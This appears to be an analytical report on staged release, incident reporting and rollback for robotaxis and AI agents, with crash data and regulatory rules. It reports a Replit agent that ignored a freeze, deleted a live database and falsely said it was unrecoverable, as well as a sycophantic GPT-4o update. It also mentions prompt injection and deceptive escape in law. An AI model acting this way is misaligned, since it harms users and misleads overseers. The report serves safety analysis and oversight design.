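| Hard braking | A car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Tests only |
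| Collision | Any California crash that the company must report to the federal regulator | Tests and deployment |
| Miles travelled | The autonomous miles each vehicle drives | Tests and deployment |

Companies report test failures, immobilisations, hard braking and mileage every month. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, deployed fleets report mileage, immobilisations and relevant failures every quarter. Reporting is clearly faster than before, when a disengagement on December 1, 2024 became public only in February 2026, almost 15 months later.

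The California DMV's testing rules now also require companies to report every takeover after a relevant failure, even if a simulation predicts that the car would have avoided a crash on its own. A company might otherwise leave such takeovers out to make its record look better.

Police officers provide another check that doesn't depend on the company noticing its own mistake. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent.

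Each measure still has gaps. The definition of immobilisation covers a car that someone has to retrieve or drive, but not one that blocks a lane for ten minutes until a remote assistant responds and it moves again. Most of the long stops during the San Francisco blackout would probably not count, because people had to retrieve only a small share of the cars by hand. For immobilisations that do count, the form collects useful details, such as whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks, or was within 50 metres of another stuck car from the same company.

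Hard braking serves as a rough count of near misses. The DMV narrowed the definition after companies objected that it would include sensible reactions to other drivers, and also dropped a requirement to explain the cause of each event. The count alone doesn't show how well a car drives, since a car that brakes hard for a child may be driving well and one that fails to notice the child won't brake at all. The count is most useful when staff look at what the car was braking for, which the form records, with "no recognized object" as one possible answer.

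### The case for keeping the old reports

Consumer Watchdog had defended the disengagement reports years earlier. In a statement that Automotive Testing Technology International quoted, it said crash and disengagement reports gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology". The information was limited and unclear, but outsiders had little else to go on for companies that hadn't yet opened a service. A sudden change such as Nuro's at least gave them a reason to ask what had happened.

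A stronger argument is that the new rule may miss takeovers in which nothing has broken. Suppose a car detects a cyclist clearly but misjudges the gap and starts to turn across her path, so the driver grabs the wheel. The old rule covered this case because safety required the driver to act. The new rule covers it only if the misjudgement counts as a "malfunction" that prevents reliable driving. The definition includes degraded performance, so a strict official could insist on a report, but a company could argue that its software had worked as designed. If companies read the rule that way, the state will lose reports of some of the most informative takeovers along with the routine ones.

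The DMV also overstates the problem in its explanation. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, but the rule covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. A clearer definition, with examples, might have fixed much of the problem. The DMV could have kept the reports with that definition, added the new measures and refused to publish a rate. This would have taken more of the companies' staff time but preserved a record going back to 2014.

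### Federal crash reports

Companies must also report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs until April 2028. They cover crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window includes crashes in which the system handed control back just before impact.

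A company has five calendar days to report a crash if:

- someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment
- any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag inflates
- a truck has to tow a vehicle away

The company must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month. These include any crash with expected property damage above $1,000, and some below that, such as a crash that involves no other vehicle. Makers of driver assistance systems don't have to file these monthly reports, and they don't have to file a five-day report just because a vehicle was towed.

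The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of a crash, and notice includes a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company hasn't checked the facts. A car can also count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it swerves and another driver hits a wall. Late or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

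California has tied its own collision reports to this order, and will keep the June 2025 requirements even if the federal government withdraws the order. NHTSA warns that some totals in the public data exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same one. NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order, so a large fleet can have more reports than a small one even if its cars are safer. A company may also ask to keep confidential whether the car was inside its operating domain, which is one of the facts an outsider would most want when judging a staged release.

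The order works well for collisions but misses almost everything else. The five-day rule applied when the Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, but not when another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. NHTSA can still investigate such cases, but it has to learn about them from other sources.

### When users interrupt an agent

The closest data for software agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studied how people supervise Claude Code and the agents that customers build on Anthropic's models. It measured how often users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions, and how often they interrupted it during a turn, meaning the work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.

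| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, which would count as worse performance on a measure like miles per disengagement. Anthropic attributes the difference to how the two groups supervise. New users approve each action in advance and have little reason to interrupt later, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

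A small formula shows why the rate alone can't settle the matter. If people interrupt only when the agent has made a mistake, then

interruption rate = share of turns with a mistake × share of mistakes the user catches

Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10% of turns and users catch half of the mistakes, so they intervene in 5% of turns. If they learn to catch nine in ten, the intervention rate rises to 9% and the agent does less damage. But the rate also rises to 9% if users still catch half and the agent goes wrong in 18% of turns. To tell these two cases apart, someone has to check a sample of the turns that nobody interrupted.

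Real users also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions with Claude's help. In 32%, the user was adding missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. A safety report that counted all of these would have the same fault as one that counted every routine disengagement.

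Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for the rise. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the default settings pushed new users towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual, since those who disliked the agent had probably already stopped using it. Code is easier to test than a contract or a diagnosis, so the pattern may not appear in other kinds of work.

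The study can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Anthropic's later experiment with planted commands gives some reason to doubt that they did, because testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But that experiment tested approvals rather than interruptions, so both findings could be right. People may respond poorly to approval prompts after answering many of them and still notice when work is going wrong.

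The choice of denominator can also affect how the results look. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't conflict with the 9%, which is a share of turns for a different group of people. But a developer free to choose between such measures could publish whichever looked better.

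The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A good report would count these stops separately, because an agent that asks before a risky step is doing what its developer wants.

Anthropic knows much less about agents that other companies build on its models. It can see individual tool calls, such as a request to run a program or send an email, but can't reliably link them into whole tasks. In a sample of nearly a million calls, it judged that 0.8% were irreversible and that 73% involved a person in some way, a figure it treats as an upper limit. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the firm that runs the agent, which knows what the task was and how it ended.

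### What the law requires of AI developers

Laws on AI incidents focus on disasters. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same term for a similar set of events but gives large developers much less time to report them. The EU's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models and defines a serious incident more broadly. A voluntary code of practice, signed by several large developers, adds reporting deadlines.

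| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls and so raises that risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
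| US, robotaxi crashes | Injury, or as little as $1,000 of damage | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month |

California defines a catastrophic risk much as OpenAI's governance framework does, with a damage threshold of $1 billion. By comparison, a robotaxi company has to report a dent that costs $1,000 to repair.

Most agent failures fall far below the American reporting thresholds. If an agent deletes a customer's mailbox, pays $840 to a fraudster, sends one client's file to another or wipes a company's database at a cost of $200,000, neither state requires the developer to report it. The EU might require a report about the database if officials considered its loss serious harm to property, and a large leak of personal data could count as a breach of fundamental rights law. Near misses would not have to be reported anywhere.

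Even the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 don't fit California's definition well. The known harm was far below $1 billion, and nobody was hurt. On a plain reading, the state's law would have required a report only if a model had deceived Anthropic to escape its controls and shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic disclosed the incidents anyway, and outsiders learned a lot from them.

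High reporting thresholds have some justification, because a developer with millions of users could send a small state office more reports of misfiled emails than it could handle, and an emergency office has no use for them. But crash reporting rules avoid this problem by requiring a quick report for serious harm and a monthly table for the rest. They also require both the manufacturer and the operator to report, which would suit software agents because the firm that installs an agent often sees the damage first.

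### A monthly report for an agent

A useful report on agents needs a denominator, the cause of each intervention, the severity of each event and a count of near misses. Suppose an IT supplier runs the same invoice agent for 100 small workshops like the one described earlier. Each workshop receives 100 invoices a month, for a total of 10,000 tasks. The numbers below are invented.

| Line in the report | This month |
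|---|---|
| Invoices handled | 10,000 |
| Put on hold by the automatic checks | 480 |
| Payments scheduled by the agent | 9,520 |
| Interventions by people | 120 |
| Cause: the agent made a mistake | 45 |
| Cause: a fraud got past the checks | 3 |
| Cause: the bank or the software failed | 22 |
| Cause: the owner changed her mind | 30 |
| Cause: a precaution, with nothing wrong | 20 |
| Random audit of the other 9,400 payments | 500 checked, 2 mistakes found |

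The supplier counts payments separately from invoices because a payment is the step that can lose money. Otherwise, an agent that read a million emails and made ten payments could have a tiny failure rate per action while getting half its payments wrong.

People intervened once every 83 invoices. Only 48 of the 120 interventions involved a mistake or a fraud, which is one such intervention every 208 invoices. The supplier should publish both figures, along with its rules for assigning causes. An outsider should reclassify a random sample of the interventions, because the easiest way for the supplier to improve the second figure would be to record mistakes as precautions.

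The audit gives a very rough estimate of how many mistakes people missed. Two mistakes in 500 payments would mean about 38 in all 9,400, so owners would have caught 48 of about 86 problems, or 56%. With only two mistakes in the sample, the true number missed could plausibly be from 5 to 135, and the share caught from 26% to 91%. Pooling four months of audits would narrow these ranges considerably. If interventions then rose while the audits found fewer mistakes, the supplier could conclude that owners were supervising better.

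Next, the supplier sorts the 48 problems by how much harm they did.

| Severity | Definition | This month |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Only the last safeguard, or luck, prevented harm | 31 |
| Minor | The firm put it right within a week and lost less than $100 | 14 |
| Moderate | A loss of $100 to $10,000, or confidential information sent to one wrong recipient | 3 |
| Serious | A loss above $10,000, a wider leak of personal data, or any injury | 0 |

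All three frauds were near misses. The invoices came with forged delivery notes, so they passed every check, but the owners happened to spot them during the one-day delay before payment. The bank's list wouldn't have helped, because the suppliers named on the invoices were on it. The supplier can now see that it relies on the delay more than anyone intended and needs a better way to confirm deliveries.

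The three moderate events were double payments at three workshops, $2,250 in total, within two days of an update to the accounting software. The update had switched off the check for repeated invoice numbers. Each owner saw only one odd payment, but the common cause is obvious in the joint report. The supplier should add together all losses from one cause before it assigns a severity. Otherwise, a fault that cost 1,000 firms $90 each would count as 1,000 minor events.

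A month with no serious events is weak evidence of safety, as was Tesla's clean record over 380,000 miles. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300 tasks, which would mean about 300 serious events a month if the supplier grew to a million invoices a month. Near misses are valuable because they are common enough to show a change long before serious events do.

People report near misses only if doing so doesn't hurt them. Since 1976, American aviation has used a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which can't punish anyone. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty for it. An IT supplier that lost customers whenever it published a high count of near misses would soon start undercounting them. Customers and insurers should therefore worry more about a supplier that reports no near misses than about one that reports many.

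## Pausing, restricting and reversing a release

When incident reports reveal a serious fault, someone has to decide how much of the service to withdraw. A robotaxi company in California faces five main measures, listed from mildest to strongest.

| Measure | Who can order it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower conditions | The company or the DMV; local emergency officials, for a short time | Waymo off the freeways, November 2026 |
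| Smaller fleet | The company or the DMV | Cruise in San Francisco, August 2023 |
| Paused service | The company | Waymo during the San Francisco blackout |
| Software recall | The company, which must act when it finds a safety defect; NHTSA can order one if it refuses | Waymo's school bus recall, December 2025 |
| Suspended permit | The DMV; the Public Utilities Commission for passenger service | Cruise, October 2023 |

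A software recall is often milder in practice than a pause. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo handles software recalls by updating the cars while they stay in service, whereas a recall for a faulty gearbox sends the car to a garage. A software recall still ranks above a pause because it is a formal, public admission of a safety defect, which the company then has a legal duty to fix. A company can begin and end a pause without explaining either decision.

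### Cruise, October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, which is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition. The car dragged the woman, who was still underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and she suffered severe injuries.

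Cruise met state, city and federal officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full video on October 13. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole recording at the meeting.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm concluded that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but that a poor internet connection had disrupted it in some meetings and staff had left officials to notice the dragging for themselves. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first written crash report to NHTSA. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.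 Because Cruise was paying for the investigation, the findings most damaging to the company are probably the most reliable.

On October 24 the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found that the cars were unsafe for the public and, separately, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers in California. Two days later, it paused driverless operations in every city.

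In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars to correct a fault in how they pulled over after a crash, and its chief executive resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. Over the following year it accepted penalties of $112,500 from the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million from NHTSA. It also paid $500,000 to settle with federal prosecutors and admitted filing a false report. It returned to a few cities with safety drivers but did not resume driverless rides for the public. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing competition and the time and money needed to grow.

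Honest reporting was therefore a condition of staying in service. The company owns the cameras and the records, so the DMV can't judge whether a service is safe if the company gives it an incomplete account. Cruise had an update for the pull-over fault about five weeks after the crash, but the update gave officials no reason to trust the company's next crash report. The fines were small compared with the loss of the permits. Philip Koopman made a similar point about California's new traffic notices for driverless cars, telling Rodriguez (2026) in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company" and that what matters is what follows.

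Dishonesty alone may not have decided the outcome. The DMV was already worried about Cruise's driving, and General Motors might have tired of the losses anyway. A company that fully reported the same crash might still have been suspended, but it would have had a much better chance of a short suspension.

### Restrictions and exclusion zones

In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed. Under rules adopted in April 2026, the DMV can now impose limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather conditions without a company's agreement when public safety requires it. If a company's cars handled heavy rain badly, for example, the DMV could keep them off wet roads without restricting the rest of the service.

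If officials can only suspend a permit, they may hesitate to act on a moderate fault, because a suspension leaves every rider without service and may ruin the company. A narrow restriction is easier to justify, so it is easier to impose early. However, a large company may come to treat occasional restrictions as a routine part of business and release its next version just as quickly.

The DMV can still revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard". Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". A company that wants to make any of seven specified changes, such as operating on different days, has to apply for a modified permit, which requires more test miles and safety documents. A restriction can therefore take effect much faster than an expansion, which is sensible when the evidence is uncertain. The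 rules may not last, because the Teamsters union has promised to challenge them in court and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

Local emergency officials can now also send robotaxi companies an electronic message that marks out an area around an emergency, such as a building fire. Each company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave and stay out until the incident is over. The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars break the rule.

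The company must send its instruction within two minutes, but a car may take much longer to leave the area. This rule should work well for a fire on one block. It would have helped less in the San Francisco blackout, when cars were stuck in jammed streets waiting for answers. Cities could check how well the system works by recording how many cars remain in the area after five minutes.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

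California used its power over location against Waymo in November 2026. It was the second freeway restriction in six months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 18 | Waymo cars drive into active construction zones; a state restriction and a nationwide freeway pause follow |
| June | Waymo recalls almost 4,000 cars |
| July 29 | Freeway driving begins to return |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes |
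| November 9 | Three more |
| November 11 | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways |
| November 17 | News of Waymo's nationwide freeway pause |
| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars |

In the first round, Waymo cars in San Francisco and Phoenix drove into closed areas, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* adds that some had passed ramp-closure signs. Waymo made changes and began returning to freeways at the end of July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

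Even after the changes, three cars entered the closure near Burlingame on November 5, and a day later another tried to get past the highway patrol's traffic break. Rivers reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order covered only California, but about six days later Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. That was the right decision, since the same software drove the cars there, but it would have been better to stop the trips on November 11.

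Most of Waymo's service kept running. Sataua (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company was still providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Passengers lost some fast routes, whereas Cruise's customers had lost the whole service. Honesty alone doesn't explain the difference, because Cruise's car had seriously injured someone.

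One of the November recalls covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent fix by November 30, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other covers police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for this second recall on November 6, about two weeks before filing it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

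A completed recall shows that the company installed an update, but the update may not work. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had failed to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

KQED reports that the DMV will lift the freeway restriction when Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) lists construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards among the things the cars must handle safely. Neither account gives a number of miles or a pass mark.

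A rough calculation shows how much evidence such a test needs. Waymo had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to November 9. To be 95% confident that a fix had at least halved that rate, it would need a clean record over about

3 ÷ (0.5 × 11 ÷ 40) ≈ 22 days

of driving at the old freeway mileage. A test fleet that covered a twentieth of that mileage would need more than a year. Waymo can shorten this by sending test cars to work zones on purpose and counting each time a specialist has to steer away, since waiting for cars to come across closures by chance wastes most of the miles.

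Waymo could also have suspended freeway trips sooner. If the first eight incidents were evenly spread, the third came in mid-October, about three weeks before the cars entered the closure near Burlingame. In that case, a rule written in July, such as "suspend freeway trips after three closed-lane entries in 30 days", would have taken the cars off the freeway before the Burlingame incident.

### Rolling back a hosted model

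A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it faster than a company can take its robotaxis off a city's streets. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or false beliefs.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints to act, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. People had used the faulty version for a whole weekend before the first partial fix.

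Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called that the wrong decision. A stop condition based only on measured scores would have missed this fault too, so testers need a way to delay a release when something seems wrong, even if their concern doesn't show up in the scores.

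A developer can't recall a model, such as GPT-2, once people have downloaded it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a language model, and took them down within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then people had posted copies elsewhere.

Withdrawing even a hosted model can be difficult because customers come to depend on it. A firm may have written its instructions and checks for one dated version, and an older or newer version may put a supplier's name in a different field or call tools in a different order. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them objected. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra because it never released the model, so no customers depended on it.

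A developer can often leave the model in place and remove only a dangerous permission, such as the ability to send files. Customers keep most of what they built, and the change can take effect in minutes. It also preserves recent protection against prompt injection, which rolling back to an older version might remove.

### What a rollback doesn't restore

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran commands that erased his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it.

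Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, promised a simpler way to restore a backup, and said it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

Separating the databases was the most important change, because Lemkin's freeze had been only an instruction to the model. Returning to an earlier model would not have restored any records, and Lemkin got his data back only because a usable copy existed. The agent's false statement about the backup is also a good reason to have a person or a separate program assess the damage after an incident.

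Other actions can't be undone by restoring a backup. A bank may recover money sent to a fraudster if it acts before the fraudster moves the money on. An email can't be taken back once the recipient has read it, and a leaked password has to be changed. When CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty file, that didn't repair the machines the file had already crashed.

An agent's earlier actions can keep causing harm after a rollback. It may have scheduled tasks for next week, or saved notes that include instructions from a malicious web page. If the restored version reads those notes, it may follow the instructions again. Before switching the agent back on, the firm should cancel pending tasks, quarantine the notes and replace any passwords the agent held.

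### Stop conditions for an agent service

A company should set the conditions for stopping a release before it is under pressure to continue. This example uses the IT supplier that runs invoice agents for 100 workshops and handles 10,000 invoices a month. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Signal | Threshold | What stops | Person responsible | Time limit | Test for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
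| A payment breaks a bank limit | One | All payments | Engineer on duty | 5 minutes | The bank confirms the limits, and every attempt to break them fails |
| Double payments | Two workshops in a week | All payments; software returns to the last version | Engineer on duty | 15 minutes | No double payments in 1,000 replayed invoices, including 50 planted repeats |
| Hidden instructions in invoices | Three workshops in a day | All reading of new invoices | Security lead | 30 minutes | The agent resists the original text and 200 variations |
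| Invoices on hold | 10% of a day's total, about twice the usual share | New payments | Engineer on duty | 1 hour | Staff find the cause and process a day's invoices in a sandbox with a normal share on hold |
| Mistakes in the monthly audit | Five in 500 payments | New customers | Head of operations | 1 working day | No more than two in the next 500 |
| Activity records missing | 10 minutes | Everything | Automatic stop, then engineer on duty | At once | Complete records for a full test day |

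A payment that breaks a bank limit needs a threshold of one because the bank should make such payments impossible. The monthly audit needs a higher threshold because even a good month will contain a few mistakes. If the normal average is two mistakes in 500, a threshold of five would cause a false alarm about once every 19 months. If mistakes became three times as common, each audit would have about a 71% chance of reaching that threshold. Lowering it to four would catch more real problems but cause a false alarm about once every seven months.

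The agent schedules about 57 payments an hour across all the workshops, so roughly 14 more would go into the queue during a 15-minute delay. The supplier could still cancel them during the one-day wait, but without that wait, a 15-minute delay would be too long.

The accounting update caused double payments at three workshops. This rule would have stopped payments after the second case, but only if someone had seen both cases. The supplier should therefore compare payments across all the workshops every day.

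The engineer on duty should be able to stop the service without asking anyone, and should face no criticism for a false alarm. Restarting should require a second person who has no sales target. While payments are stopped, the supplier should send owners a list of their bills due that week so they can pay them themselves.

Every few months, the supplier should practise a stop on a quiet day without warning the engineer. It should plant a double payment in two test accounts and time how long staff take to notice it, decide to stop the agent and block the next payment. If a stop that is supposed to take 15 minutes takes 50, the supplier has to speed it up or make the agent work more slowly.

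## What the evidence shows

People who favour staged release often cite Waymo's crash record. It is strong evidence that the cars are safe on the streets where they now drive, but much weaker evidence that staged release made them safer, because a company could in principle build equally safe cars and release them all at once.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes safety figures for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would probably have had over the same distance in the same places.

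| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At these rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the numbers are about 3 and 58. Waymo's figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

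The cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. The gap is smaller for rear-end collisions (88, compared with an expected 169), probably because even a careful driver can do little about the car behind.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the traffic estimates include the miles that both cars drove. The average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look much worse than it is.

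The federal regulator NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive, because people crash more often in dense parts of a city. If a third of its driving in a city is downtown, the human crash rate downtown gets a third of the weight in that city's benchmark. The benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 for Phoenix.

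Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for this because it has no data on human drivers' mileage by time of day. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car, because police records of human drivers' crashes don't count untouched cars either.

### What other researchers found

Waymo's researchers have published their methods and earlier results in peer-reviewed journals. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.14 million driverless miles, but that figure was based on only about three Waymo crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles, enough to test serious injuries and 11 types of crash separately. Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than human drivers' in any of the 11. At 271.3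 million miles, the overall reduction is 82%.

These studies are peer-reviewed but not independent of Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, did its own analysis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. These cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

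Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half the human benchmark Waymo used. They removed Waymo's minor crashes, which lowered its rate to 0.28, rather than adjusting the human rate for unreported crashes or for the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. The two methods therefore gave almost the same percentage reduction in injury crashes, despite being very different. Comparing Waymo's own higher figure of 0.67 with the lower human rate of 1.49 is unfair to Waymo, but even then its cars have 55% fewer injury crashes.

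The number of injuries avoided is much less certain than the percentage. Waymo announced in September that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. At the IIHS rates, the same mileage would mean about 330 fewer injury crashes.

The IIHS study is still a preprint and has some weaknesses. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though on few miles. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Data on airbag crashes partly address this concern, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo reports the same 82% reduction in those crashes.

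Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 0.78 property damage claims per million driverless miles for Waymo and 3.26 per million miles for human drivers. Waymo had no injury claims. According to the paper, the human rate relied on estimated mileage, which may be wrong.

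A larger study, covering 25.3 million miles in four cities, also compared Waymo with recent cars that have driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, which helps answer the objection that it looks safer only because many people drive old cars.

Individual crash reports show who hit whom. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

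| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Another vehicle or a cyclist hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing touched the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear responsibility | 4 |

Waymo wrote the reports, so they may favour its cars. Even so, most of the crashes would have been hard for the Waymo cars to avoid. The cars' likely mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US Route 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right lane. A driver who tried to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes like this because nothing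 touched its car.

Critics also object to the choice of human drivers with whom robotaxis are compared. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* argues that robotaxis will replace professional drivers, so professionals are the right comparison. The study behind it claimed that Waymo did worse than New York's for-hire drivers on deaths and serious injuries. The researchers later retracted that analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on an article by Nessen (2026). The argument for a comparison with professional drivers is still reasonable, but there is no good public data to test it.

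Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm. The Verge Today describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and notes that such delays rarely appear in federal crash data. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and includes almost no driving in snow. Waymo's cars are very probably much safer than the average driver on city streets in mild weather, but there is little evidence about other conditions.

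### How much trouble-free driving proves

A small fleet may go a long time without a crash through luck. If the chance of a harmful event on each mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

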